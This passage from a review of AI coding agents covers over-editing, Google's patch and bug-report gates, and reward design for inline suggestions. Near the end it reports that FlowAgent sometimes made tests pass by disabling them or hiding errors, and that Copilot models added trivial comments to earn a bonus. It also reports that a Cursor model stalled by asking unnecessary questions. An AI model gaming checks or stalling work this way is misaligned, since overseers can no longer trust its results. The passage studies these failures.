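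The stricter check has its own bias toward developers, because it uses their patches as the standard. Any developer's block that changes behavior matches automatically, so 84% of the developers' untested blocks were counted as needed. A developer would get credit even for an unnecessary change of this kind, and an agent would get none for handling a useful case the developer had missed. The lenient version removes this bias but also gives agents credit for changes nobody asked for.

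None of the three measures settles whether agents or developers over-edit more. But under all three, most of the agents' code blocks were needed, which is surprising given the ratio of 2.33. The researchers ran the stricter check only on SWE-bench Verified. Agents and developers nearly tied on DeepSWE, at 0.797 and 0.785, but that result might also change under the stricter check.

Human reviewers have not yet judged the blocks, so the researchers instead checked how many were outside every function the developer had changed. Of the blocks that could be removed without making any test fail, 43% were outside those functions, compared with 18% of all the agents' code blocks. A block's size was no better than chance at predicting whether it was outside them.

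### Cleaning up a finished patch

The simplest remedy would be to ask for a small patch. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, systems whose prompts explicitly asked for minimal changes produced patches about as large as those from systems whose prompts didn't mention size. This result seems to contradict the one for single functions, where one line in the prompt reduced excess edit distance by a third, but it is weak evidence that such instructions fail. Luo and colleagues compared different systems, not the same system with and without the instruction, and their line counts include tests.

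Deleting leftovers from debugging would not help much either. In the Microsoft experiments, agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix and only 4% while exploring the code or reproducing the bug. Stopping an agent as soon as its own tests passed raised the share of needed code only from 0.700 to 0.710, because the agent had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

The researchers then tried two ways of removing unneeded code from a finished patch. In a self-audit, they give the model the issue and its own patch, and ask it to write a justification for each block and remove those it can't justify. In test-guided removal, a program deletes a block whenever the agent's tests and the project's existing tests still pass without it. Here precision is the share of removed blocks that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded blocks that were removed, both according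 to the stricter check.

| | Self-audit | Test-guided removal |
|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Code blocks removed | 1,238 | 863 |
| Precision | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Recall | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Patches that still worked | 98.2% | 89.1% |

The self-audit removed 813 unneeded blocks and 425 needed ones. Test-guided removal removed about 400 unneeded blocks and 460 needed ones, so it does more harm than good even if losing a needed block is only as bad as keeping an unneeded one. Most of its mistakes involved behavior that neither the project's tests nor the agent's tests covered.

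The 89.1% also makes test-guided removal look safer than it is. The program never deletes a patch's last code block, and 1,468 of the 2,495 patches had only one, so it couldn't damage them. About a quarter of the other 1,027 patches stopped working.

Agents' tests can also make unnecessary code harder to remove, because an agent that adds an unneeded feature may write a test that fails when the feature is deleted. In a simulation on almost all of the SWE-bench Verified patches, 23% of the unneeded blocks could not be deleted without making one of the agents' tests fail.

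The self-audits were somewhat selective. Among blocks the benchmark's tests didn't cover, models dropped 40.5% of those that changed behavior the developer had left alone, but only 14.7% of those that behaved like the developer's patch. Still, the precision of 66% is below the 80% threshold in the earlier example. Under that example's assumptions, an agent should flag such blocks for the reviewer instead of deleting them.

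Luo and colleagues built RECAP, a system that shortens patches using a separate 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on pairs of large and concise patches. Some of the training patches were already concise, and the model had to return them unchanged, much like the correct sentences in grammar training. On patches from four agent systems, RECAP reduced the average size from 3.4 times that of the developers' patches to about the same size. The number of solved tasks, out of 500, changed by between −4 and +24. When the researchers instead prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the patches, each system solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks.

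RECAP does much better than prompting, but smaller patches aren't always better. Most of the concise patches in its training data came from SWE-bench, which strips out the developers' tests, so the model may have learned to delete useful tests along with unneeded code.

### Patches that maintainers would not merge

Tests can't show whether a maintainer would accept a patch. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three Python projects review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

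This result might seem to confirm that agents over-edit, but unneeded changes were only one possible reason for rejection. Maintainers chose from three main reasons:

- The patch didn't fix the issue properly or had bugs.
- It changed unrelated code and broke something.
- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

An unneeded change could fall under the second or third reason, but METR didn't count such changes separately. METR also deleted leftover debugging files before the review and told maintainers to ignore testing requirements, so the rejections are weak evidence of how maintainers would judge the extra tests that make agents' patches so large.

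GPT-5 did worse on code quality than the Claude models. This is consistent with its large rewrites of single functions, although quality covers much more than edit size. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, as human contributors usually do.

A benchmark from the coding company Cognition grades unneeded changes separately. For each task, maintainers limit which files an agent may change and how many lines (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). For some tasks, a language model also checks that the change stays within a particular function. Tests written by the agent must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem. But the benchmark's overall score combines these checks with correctness and style, so a low score doesn't show how often an agent changed too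 much.

Maintainers' reasons for labeling a pull request "AI slop" also vary. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists a change that is too large or too small as one of many reasons, along with incorrect fixes, failed builds and violations of a project's AI policy. Maintainers closed most of the labeled pull requests without comment, so their reasons in those cases are unknown.

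### What a larger patch costs the reviewer

An unneeded change also takes time to review, which is the term c in the decision rule. Older studies that the Microsoft researchers cite, including a 2018 study of code review at Google, found that larger changes take longer to review. Luo and colleagues cite a 2014 study suggesting that reviewers object more to irrelevant changes mixed in with the fix than to the size of a change.

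For agents' pull requests, the link between size and rejection is hard to interpret. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes a study in which maintainers merged larger changes less often. But when researchers examined rejected pull requests by hand, most had failed for other reasons, such as duplicating existing work, failing tests or builds, or getting no further attention from reviewers. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analyzed 40,214 pull requests by people and agents and found that the submitter's characteristics most influenced whether maintainers merged them.

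The time until a merge also doesn't measure how much work reviewing took. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median agent pull request was merged sooner than the median human one in every month studied. At first, maintainers merged more than half of the agents' pull requests without review, so a quick merge could mean that nobody had looked closely. That share had fallen to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests were merged faster, but they received more comments, which suggests that reviewers had more to discuss.

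None of these studies measures how long reviewers spend on unneeded code, and the Microsoft results give only a rough idea of how much there is to read. An agent's patch on SWE-bench Verified had 4.5 blocks on average, including tests and documentation, and slightly fewer than half were needed to pass the benchmark's tests. The reviewer also has to read the rest, though some of it may be welcome.

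In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), practitioners suggested requiring smaller, staged changes when an AI-written patch affects several modules, and keeping AI-written refactoring "narrow and mechanical".

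## Google's repair system: setting thresholds before and after a fix is written

Google runs an agent called Passerine that attempts to fix bugs reported inside the company. Developers review each patch before it enters the codebase, so every wrong patch wastes their time. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026) found that a single attempt succeeded on only 11.29% of bugs reported by people. If Google had shown developers one attempt per bug, they would have seen about eight failures for every success.

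The researchers therefore added two gates. The report gate, which Google calls bug abstention, determines whether the agent should attempt a bug. The patch gate, which Google calls patch validation, determines whether a developer should see the resulting patch.

The main evaluation used 174 bugs that Google's developers had already fixed. Each fix came with a test that failed before the fix and passed after it. The agent made 20 attempts at each bug without seeing this test, and an attempt succeeded if its patch passed. This standard may be slightly lenient. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier study of the same agent with an older model. In that study, the agent produced a passing patch for 25.6% of human-reported bugs, but a patch equivalent to the developer's for only 17.9%.

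### The report gate

The report gate uses a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is given the bug's title and description and a list of the agent's tools, but none of the code. The model predicts the outcome in one word, "success" or "failure". The gate uses the probability that the model assigned to "success", rather than the word itself. If that probability is at least 0.5, the agent attempts the bug.

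At first the model's predictions were too high. They were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, while the agent's true success rate on most bugs was below 15%. Four of the researchers then read 50 other bug reports and wrote five criteria for a fixable bug, such as a clear problem, a precise location in the code and a small expected fix. Adding these criteria to the prompt brought the predictions much closer to the true rates. The success rate on bugs that passed the gate rose from 16.8% to 21.1%.

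Reports that passed averaged 1,239 characters, compared with 772 for those that didn't, and mentioned more names from the code. The gate may therefore reject a simple bug because someone described it badly.

### The patch gate

The patch gate has four steps:

1. It builds the changed code and runs the tests that depend directly on the changed files. If the bug report came with a test that reproduces the bug, it runs that test instead.
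2. It rejects any attempt in which the agent's last test run failed.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the bug report and the original contents of the files that the agent edited. It writes a fix specification, which describes what a correct fix must do.
4. The same model then judges the patch against the specification. It answers yes or no, with an explanation.

The patch also gets a confidence score. The score is zero if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, it is

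score = e^(average log probability of the tokens in the response)

In one case, a pricing calculator wrongly doubled the size of incremental backups. The specification named the multiplication to remove and listed what had to stay the same, including a compression ratio and the calculations for other services. The agent's patch removed only the multiplication and passed the gate.

With the specification, the gate rejected 58% of the bad patches that had passed the builds and tests, but it also rejected 24% of the good ones. A version that used the full record of the agent's attempt instead of a specification rejected only 7% of those bad patches.

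### What developers would see

Cambronero and colleagues measured the results with a filtered success rate, which covers only the bugs and patches that get through the gates. For one patch per bug, it is the average of

good patches left for the bug / all patches left for the bug

over the bugs that still have at least one patch. Suppose one bug has four patches left, three of them good, and a second bug has one bad patch left. If the gates have removed every patch for a third bug, the rate is (0.75 + 0)/2, or 0.375. The third bug doesn't count, even if the agent had fixed it.

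The table shows the results on the 174 bugs. The moderate setting of the patch gate keeps the top-scoring quarter of patches, and the strict setting keeps the top tenth. The last two columns follow from the published rates, assuming a developer sees one randomly chosen remaining patch for each bug.

| Gates | Bugs still served | Filtered success rate | Good patches shown | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
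| None | 174 (100%) | 0.11 | 20 | 154 |
| Report gate | 39 (22%) | 0.21 | 8 | 31 |
| Patch gate, moderate | 107 (61%) | 0.21 | 22 | 85 |
| Patch gate, strict | 59 (34%) | 0.29 | 17 | 42 |
| Both, moderate | 25 (14%) | 0.35 | 9 | 16 |
| Both, strict | 12 (7%) | 0.53 | 6 | 6 |

With both gates at the strict setting, about half of the patches (0.53) are good, but 93% of the bugs get no patch. The 0.53 is a rough figure because it comes from only 12 bugs.

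The report gate causes most of the lost fixes. Across 20 attempts, the agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once. The published rates imply that the gate let through about 17 of these 47, along with 21 of the 127 that the agent never fixed. The gate does save computing, because the agent doesn't attempt blocked bugs.

The strict patch gate rejects 84% of good patches but loses a smaller share of bugs, because with 20 attempts per bug, a good patch can remain even after most are rejected. With a single attempt, the share of bugs that get a good patch past the gate falls from about 11% to about 4%.

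The report gate surprisingly helps even when the patch gate is in place, though the patch gate also sees the bug report. The researchers suspect that a model shown a finished patch readily accepts it as working, while a model shown only the report judges how clear the report is.

The researchers also tested the patch gate on null pointer exceptions, which occur when a program tries to use an object that doesn't exist. They skipped the report gate because the reports were machine-generated and recorded where the program had failed. Code owners or the researchers judged the patches. Among patches that passed the builds and tests, the strict setting raised the acceptance rate from 0.38 to 0.62, but reduced the number of bugs for which developers would see a patch from 135 to 21. By the same calculation as before, developers would see about 13 good patches instead of 51, and 8 bad ones instead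 of 84.

The gate helped less when a bug report came with a test that reproduced the bug. One set of 50 bugs had been found by sanitizers, which are tools that check a running program for memory errors and similar faults. Half of the patches that passed the test for these bugs were acceptable, and the strict gate raised this to 62%. The gate made no useful difference for data races, where two parts of a program use the same data at once. A patch that locks the data stops the race, but it may lock too much code for a developer to accept.

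### Fixed cut-offs and percentiles

The report gate has a fixed cut-off of 0.5, so the number of bugs it lets through depends on what people report. The patch gate's moderate and strict settings are percentiles, so they let through a fixed share of patches. A percentile suits a team with limited review time. If 300 patches pass the tests each week and reviewers can read 30, the team can set the cut-off at the 90th percentile.

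The team needs a batch of earlier scores to find the percentile. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a study of when language models should stop reasoning and abstain, set such a cut-off on half of a test set to reach a chosen abstention rate. The rate on the other half missed that target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. However, both halves came from the same source, and a team's bugs may change over time.

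A percentile cutoff also doesn't depend on how good the patches are. Reviewers see the top tenth even in a week when every patch is wrong, and they don't see the other nine tenths even when every patch is right.

Neither method needs calibrated scores. The report gate's model gave each bug it let through at least a 50% chance of success, but the agent succeeded in only 21% of its attempts to fix them. The gate still helped, because bugs with higher scores tended to be easier to fix. The patch gate's score depends on how predictable the wording of the response was, so it isn't a probability of success. Two bad patches that the gate accepted scored 0.63 and 0.60, close to the 0.65 of a good one.

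A developer could instead state the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide when to abstain, but models tend not to follow such instructions. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rates of eight open models by less than five percentage points. At a threshold of 0.75, applying the threshold outside the model gave better results for seven of the eight.

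### When the model behind the gate changes

Scores can drift when a company replaces the model that produces them. If a new model scores every patch 0.1 higher, a fixed cut-off lets more patches through, while a percentile cut-off lets through the same ones. Cambronero and colleagues give this as one reason to use percentiles.

A new model may also rank the patches differently, and a percentile cut-off can't correct that. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mostly in being more lenient, yet 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no cut-off could separate them, and 59% of the top group changed.

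Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 test calls on a fixed set of examples before switching to a new model. The examples should come from the team's own work, because the Mistral model that failed on research proposals could still tell good from bad in a set of code reviews.

### From reviewer minutes to a cut-off

Cambronero and colleagues chose their settings to reduce wasted reviews, but an appendix outlines how to weigh reviewers' time against the value of a fix. Let V be the value of closing a bug with a fix, C the cost of leaving it open, H the cost of reviewing a patch and p the probability that the patch is right. A good patch then brings a benefit of V + C, and a patch is worth showing when

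p > H / (V + C)

This is the earlier threshold formula with no harm from a wrong edit, because it assumes that the reviewer catches every bad patch.

Suppose a review takes 10 minutes, closing the bug is worth 30 minutes of a developer's time, and leaving it open wastes another 10. The cut-off is 10/40, or 0.25. If one bad patch in 20 gets past the reviewer and causes 200 minutes of damage, the expected harm of a bad patch is 10 minutes, and the cut-off rises to 20/50, or 0.4.

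Because the scores aren't calibrated, the team still has to use a sample of judged patches to find the score that corresponds to 0.25.

The next table applies the same arithmetic to the 174 bugs, again assuming that reviewers catch every bad patch. It shows the minutes gained or lost when a good patch is worth 40 minutes, as above, and when it is worth 60.

| Gates | Good patch worth 40 minutes | Good patch worth 60 minutes |
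|---|---|---|
| None | −950 | −560 |
| Report gate | −60 | +100 |
| Patch gate, moderate | −170 | +280 |
| Patch gate, strict | +90 | +440 |
| Both, moderate | +100 | +280 |
| Both, strict | +130 | +260 |

At 40 minutes, using both gates at the strict setting works slightly better than the other options. At 60 minutes, the strict patch gate alone is clearly best, because the report gate blocks too many valuable fixes. The setting with the highest success rate is therefore not always the most useful.

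The average success rate can also mislead a team choosing between settings. At 60 minutes, the cut-off is 10/60, or about 0.17, and the moderate patch gate's success rate of 0.21 is above that. But the moderate gate shows 48 more patches than the strict one and only about five more good ones. The success rate for the extra patches is therefore about 0.11, which is below the cut-off, so the team should keep the strict setting.

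### The gates in daily use

Google now uses thresholds in production both before and after a fix is written. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system picks at most one patch per bug. The system groups patches that make the same change, takes one from the largest group and breaks ties in favor of the shorter patch.

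Code owners strongly preferred a fix that came with a test reproducing the bug, but this rule made such patches less likely to be selected. Tests make a patch longer. They also vary more than fixes do, so patches with tests split into small groups and lost the vote. Cheng and colleagues tried grouping patches by the fix alone and preferring those with a test. On 120 bugs, the share of selected patches with both a working fix and a working test rose from 8% to 16%, while the share with a working fix hardly changed.

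A newer Google agent, FlowAgent, repairs tests that fail while a developer is still preparing a change. Its filters are simple rules with no confidence scores. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports that failing tests affected 2.57 million changes. The agent skipped 70% of these before attempting a repair, for example because the test was unreliable or the change had more than 1,000 lines. It later discarded 126,310 finished fixes because the developer had already edited or submitted the change.

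FlowAgent posted fixes to 295,508 changes, and developers applied them in 28,554 of those, just under 10%. Yet three experienced developers had judged 67% of its fixes correct in a sample of 195 failures. The gap is mostly because developers opened only 22% of the posted fixes. Half of all developers edit their change again within 27 minutes of a failure, so some had already started their own repair.

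FlowAgent also produced fixes that should be refused, sometimes making a test pass by disabling it, hiding the error or undoing the developer's own change. Its filters didn't check for this, and Ziftci and colleagues are adding a step that does.

### What gets past the gates

Checks weaker than Google's may filter out little. Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Is Your Automated Software Engineer Trustworthy?*, built a public benchmark for the same two decisions and found that most models failed to reject vague reports or wrong patches.

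Google's patch gate also fails when its specification is wrong. One report was a request to show whole amounts without decimals when a customer spends reward points. The agent turned off decimals everywhere the function was used, which changed cases that had been correct. The specification also left out the restriction to reward points, so even the strict gate accepted the patch. In another case, the specification named the same wrong data field as the patch.

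The gate accepts or rejects each patch as a whole, based on the model's judgment of whether it fixes the bug, so a correct fix with 50 unnecessary lines can pass. Accepted patches were only slightly smaller than rejected ones, averaging 18 changed lines compared with 23.

Both gates in the study also depend on the assumption that the code needs a change. This held for all 174 bugs because the study included only bugs that developers had fixed by changing code. The production system is meant to drop reports that need no code change, but it is hard to tell from a report alone that a bug has already been fixed. The report may still describe the bug clearly and point to the right file, which is what the report gate checks for. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents given already-fixed bugs often edit working code.

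## Inline suggestions: training a model to show nothing

Many code editors can propose a change after every keystroke. These inline suggestions usually appear as grey text at the cursor, and the developer presses Tab to accept one or keeps typing to ignore it. An unwanted suggestion harms the code only if the developer accepts it, but the developer still has to read it and may lose their train of thought. This can happen many times an hour, so in the decision rule the effort c matters more than the harm h.

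### Acting, asking and staying silent

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out when software should interrupt its user. His example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

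Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if not. The values below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | User wants the service | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If the probability that the user wants the service is p, asking is worth 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p) and doing nothing is worth 0.2p + 0.9(1 − p). These are equal at p = 0.25. By the same calculation, asking and acting are equal at p = 0.75. So LookOut should stay silent below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.75, and act above 0.75.

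These thresholds change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without help is then worse. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with long messages, and if it couldn't identify a meeting time, it showed the user a whole week instead of guessing.

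An inline suggestion is partly an action and partly a question, because it shows a finished change but waits for the developer to accept it.

### Gates trained on developers' behavior

Horvitz later helped to apply this reasoning to GitHub Copilot. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, measure costs and benefits in the developer's time. A suggestion is worth showing if the probability that the developer will accept it is above

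(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)

If checking takes 3 seconds, waiting 1, writing the code by hand 20 and editing the suggestion 4, the threshold is 4/16, or 0.25.

The researchers could not predict these times well, so their gate uses only the predicted probability of acceptance. They trained and tested it on 168,807 suggestions that Copilot had shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. The gate's inputs include the programmer's last five actions, the length of the suggestion and Copilot's confidence in it. When the context alone is informative enough, the gate decides before Copilot generates a suggestion.

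Programmers accepted 22.5% of the suggestions in the test data. At one setting, the gate would have hidden 253 of every 1,000 suggestions, including about 13 that programmers had accepted, and raised the acceptance rate to about 28%. At a stricter setting, it would have hidden 529, including about 46 accepted ones, and raised the rate to about 38%. The paper reports larger increases, but its formula subtracts too few of the accepted suggestions that would have been hidden.

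JetBrains, which makes code editors, has tested such gates on live users. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that a gate on finished suggestions raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, while the share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%. This fall was not statistically significant, but it appeared in all three languages, and each test group had only 62 to 151 users.

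A second JetBrains gate blocked about 20% of requests before the model generated a suggestion, but suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. Users changed how they worked with the tool, which created more occasions for suggestions. Tests on past data, like those of Mozannar and colleagues, can't capture such changes in behavior.

A gate may work without access to the code. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes one that used only signals such as typing speed and movement between files. It blocked 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. Blocking alone can't explain the whole increase, because even if developers would have rejected every blocked suggestion, the rate would have risen only to 18.4/0.65, or 28.3%. Something else, such as the mix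 of users or tasks, probably changed too.

### Cursor's reward for silence

Cursor, another code editor company, trained its suggestion model to output nothing when it has no good suggestion, instead of adding a gate. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a September 2025 post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, contrasts this with a gate found in Copilot in 2022, which hid suggestions that scored below 15%. The Cursor team wanted to use what the model had already learned about code and to keep it from producing bad suggestions at all.

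The model, called Tab, learns from users' responses through reinforcement learning. To illustrate the method, the post gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p is above 0.25, so below that the model gets a higher reward by showing nothing. The decision rule gives the same rewards if a useful suggestion adds 1, reading any suggestion subtracts 0.25, and a bad suggestion does no other harm. The threshold is much lower than the 0.8 in the earlier example because the developer can reject the change.

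The training method needs users' responses to the current version of the model, because older responses were to a different version. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects responses and starts the next training step within about two hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which provides plenty of data.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Assuming both models had the same number of opportunities, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, the old model would have made 700 unaccepted suggestions out of 1,000, and the new model about 487 out of 790.

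### Silence in Copilot's training data

A newer Copilot model learned when to suggest no edit from examples as well as rewards. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a first stage of training on 17,454 examples, 45% of which called for no edit. That share is much larger than in the code-repair training described earlier, most of which included no such examples.

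In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model earned no reward for suggesting an edit when the right answer was no edit. When the example contained an edit, a language model graded the response. A suggested edit had to score at least 0.8 out of 1 to earn the reward, but a response with no edit needed only 0.5. The developers found that being lenient towards responses with no edit in ambiguous cases produced models that did better with real users.

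The team also checked whether the model showed nothing in the right places, using cases where developers had accepted or rejected an earlier suggestion. After the first stage, the model was 1.59 times as likely to show nothing where developers had rejected a suggestion as where they had accepted one. After reinforcement learning, the ratio was 2.23. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the team had tuned its grader on the same test.

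The editor can also withhold suggestions. With the same model, preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing reduced dismissals per user by 22.4%.

### Rewards for any threshold

A developer can set any threshold t in the same way. If a correct answer earns 1 and silence earns 0, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t). The expected reward for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

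which is positive only when p is above t. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.8 a penalty of 4, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. At 0.25 the penalty is a third, the same ratio as in Cursor's example.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating such a threshold and its penalty in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks, including SWE-bench. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing doesn't lower a model's score. A model that adapts to the stated threshold could serve users with different tolerances for errors.

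The first attempt to train this behavior failed. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a small Qwen model mathematics problems, each with a randomly chosen threshold and the matching penalty. The model refused at about the same rate whatever the threshold was.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the step that standardises rewards within a group of attempts. Suppose two of four attempts are right and two are wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1 at a threshold of 0.5, and 1, 1, −9 and −9 at 0.9. Standardising turns both groups into +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. In PRepair, the same step magnified a tiny edit penalty enough to make it effective.

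He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation and gradually scaled the rewards down at high thresholds to keep the largest penalties from dominating training. A 4-billion-parameter model then declined to answer about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still below the 90% requested.

The training questions covered mathematics and HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table shows how well a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, met the requested accuracy thresholds on other tests. The shortfall is how far accuracy fell below the threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. For a threshold t, the reward is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, and the table gives the average.

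| Test | Shortfall after ordinary training | Shortfall after threshold training | Average reward after threshold training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 22.1 points | 0.0 points | 0.091 |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 3.8 points | 0.9 points | 0.258 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 10.8 points | 7.2 points | 0.112 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 26.5 points | 20.9 points | −0.015 |
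| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 37.2 points | 36.8 points | −0.132 |

The thresholds held on mathematics and partly on science, but failed on the last two tests. The average reward on both was negative, so a model that never answered would have done better. On SimpleQA, the model had learned to decline more questions but was hardly any better at choosing which ones. The size of the negative reward implies that only about 9% of its answers were right on average, compared with 8.3% when it had to answer every question.

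Wu and colleagues had more success when the model stated its confidence and a separate rule compared that number with the threshold. If the model states a confidence s, the reward is 2s − s² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one. The expected reward is 2sq − s², where q is the true probability of being right, and it is highest when s equals q. Training on mathematics alone gave this model a calibration error on SimpleQA close to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered far more questions correctly. But a model can score well on calibration by giving low confidence to nearly every answer, so this doesn't prove it could pick out the questions it knew.

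*CalibraRL* (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents or abstain, and also found that results on new question sets depended on which set the model had trained on. None of these experiments involved code suggestions, but a threshold learned from one group of developers or one language may not hold for another.

### What acceptance doesn't measure

Cursor's reward and most of these gates treat acceptance as a sign that a suggestion was useful. But developers may reject a good suggestion without reading it. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) counts rejections within 0.3 seconds as blind dismissals. Google's Smart Paste, which adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, used to hide some suggestions before people could respond. *Smart Paste* (2025) reports that keeping each suggestion visible for at least two seconds raised the acceptance rate by 30.4%.

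Whether a developer accepts a suggestion also depends on what they are doing when it appears. In earlier work, Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to label what they were doing when each suggestion appeared. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6%. A model trained on acceptance may therefore be learning partly about the developer's attention, not just the code.

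Rewarding acceptance also favors short suggestions. Suppose a developer would accept each line of a five-line function with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The developer would accept the whole function with a probability of about 0.59. Under Cursor's example reward, suggesting the whole function has an expected reward of 0.34, while suggesting the five lines separately has a total expected reward of 3.25. The reward therefore favors interrupting the developer five times for the same code. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and takes the size of a suggestion into account.

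Mozannar and colleagues found this bias in an experiment. They cut the correct solutions to 164 Python problems short at every point and had a model choose the version programmers would be most likely to accept. When the prompt already contained some of the solution, the model chose a version from the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it chose a single token, such as "return".

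GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that Copilot's early focus on acceptance could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters developers keep, which excludes code they soon delete. The newer Copilot model had a separate grader that rejected incomplete suggestions, such as a test without its assertion.

Rewarding longer or more numerous edits can go wrong too. When Copilot's developers gave a bonus for responses with several edits, models added trivial comments to get it. Penalising bad edits can have the opposite effect. According to a summary on daily.dev, a later Cursor model learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Horvitz's rule would discourage this by penalising each unnecessary question.

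Counting retained characters doesn't measure whether a suggestion saved time, and it doesn't reward a model for correctly staying silent. De Moor and colleagues point out that acceptance tracks how productive developers feel, and that this feeling can be misleading. They cite a 2025 study in which experienced developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken about 20% longer. Tools have improved since then, but a high acceptance rate is still weak evidence that a gate saves time. A better test would time developers on similar tasks with and without the gate, which Mozannar and colleagues left for future work.

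## Editing a person's own writing, and what developers tell their models about it

A developer can run a program to see whether it still works after a suggested edit, but there is no such test for a letter, a eulogy or an opinion essay. Whether a sentence in one of these is right depends partly on what its author meant, and an assistant usually has only the text to go by.

Suppose someone writes "I moved to Leeds. My marriage ended." and asks for better flow. "I moved to Leeds because my marriage ended" flows better, but the author may have meant that the move ended the marriage, or that the two events were unrelated. All these versions are grammatical, and only the author knows which is true. In the decision rule, p therefore becomes the probability that the author would want the change. A human annotator's correction can't establish what the author wants, because the annotator is also guessing.

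An unnecessary edit to personal writing can change its meaning, or keep the meaning but make it sound like someone else. Edits may also make many people's writing converge on one style, and damage may build up when an assistant edits the same text repeatedly. These last two harms are hard to see in any single edit.

Publishers distinguish between correcting mechanical errors such as misspellings, editing sentences for style, and reworking a whole text. Most studies of these harms involved requests for more than mechanical correction. Their results need careful reading because a requested rewrite isn't an unnecessary edit.

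### Changed meaning

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' revisions of 86 essays with the student writers' own revisions. The university students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, arguing for or against self-driving cars, and revised them after feedback from a human expert. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to revise.

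They conclude that models alter the meaning of an essay even when asked for minimal edits. But the prompt they call "minimal" asked for a rewrite: "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". Three other prompts asked the model to revise the essay generally, finish it or expand it. Only the fifth, "Revise this essay for grammar", asked for light correction.

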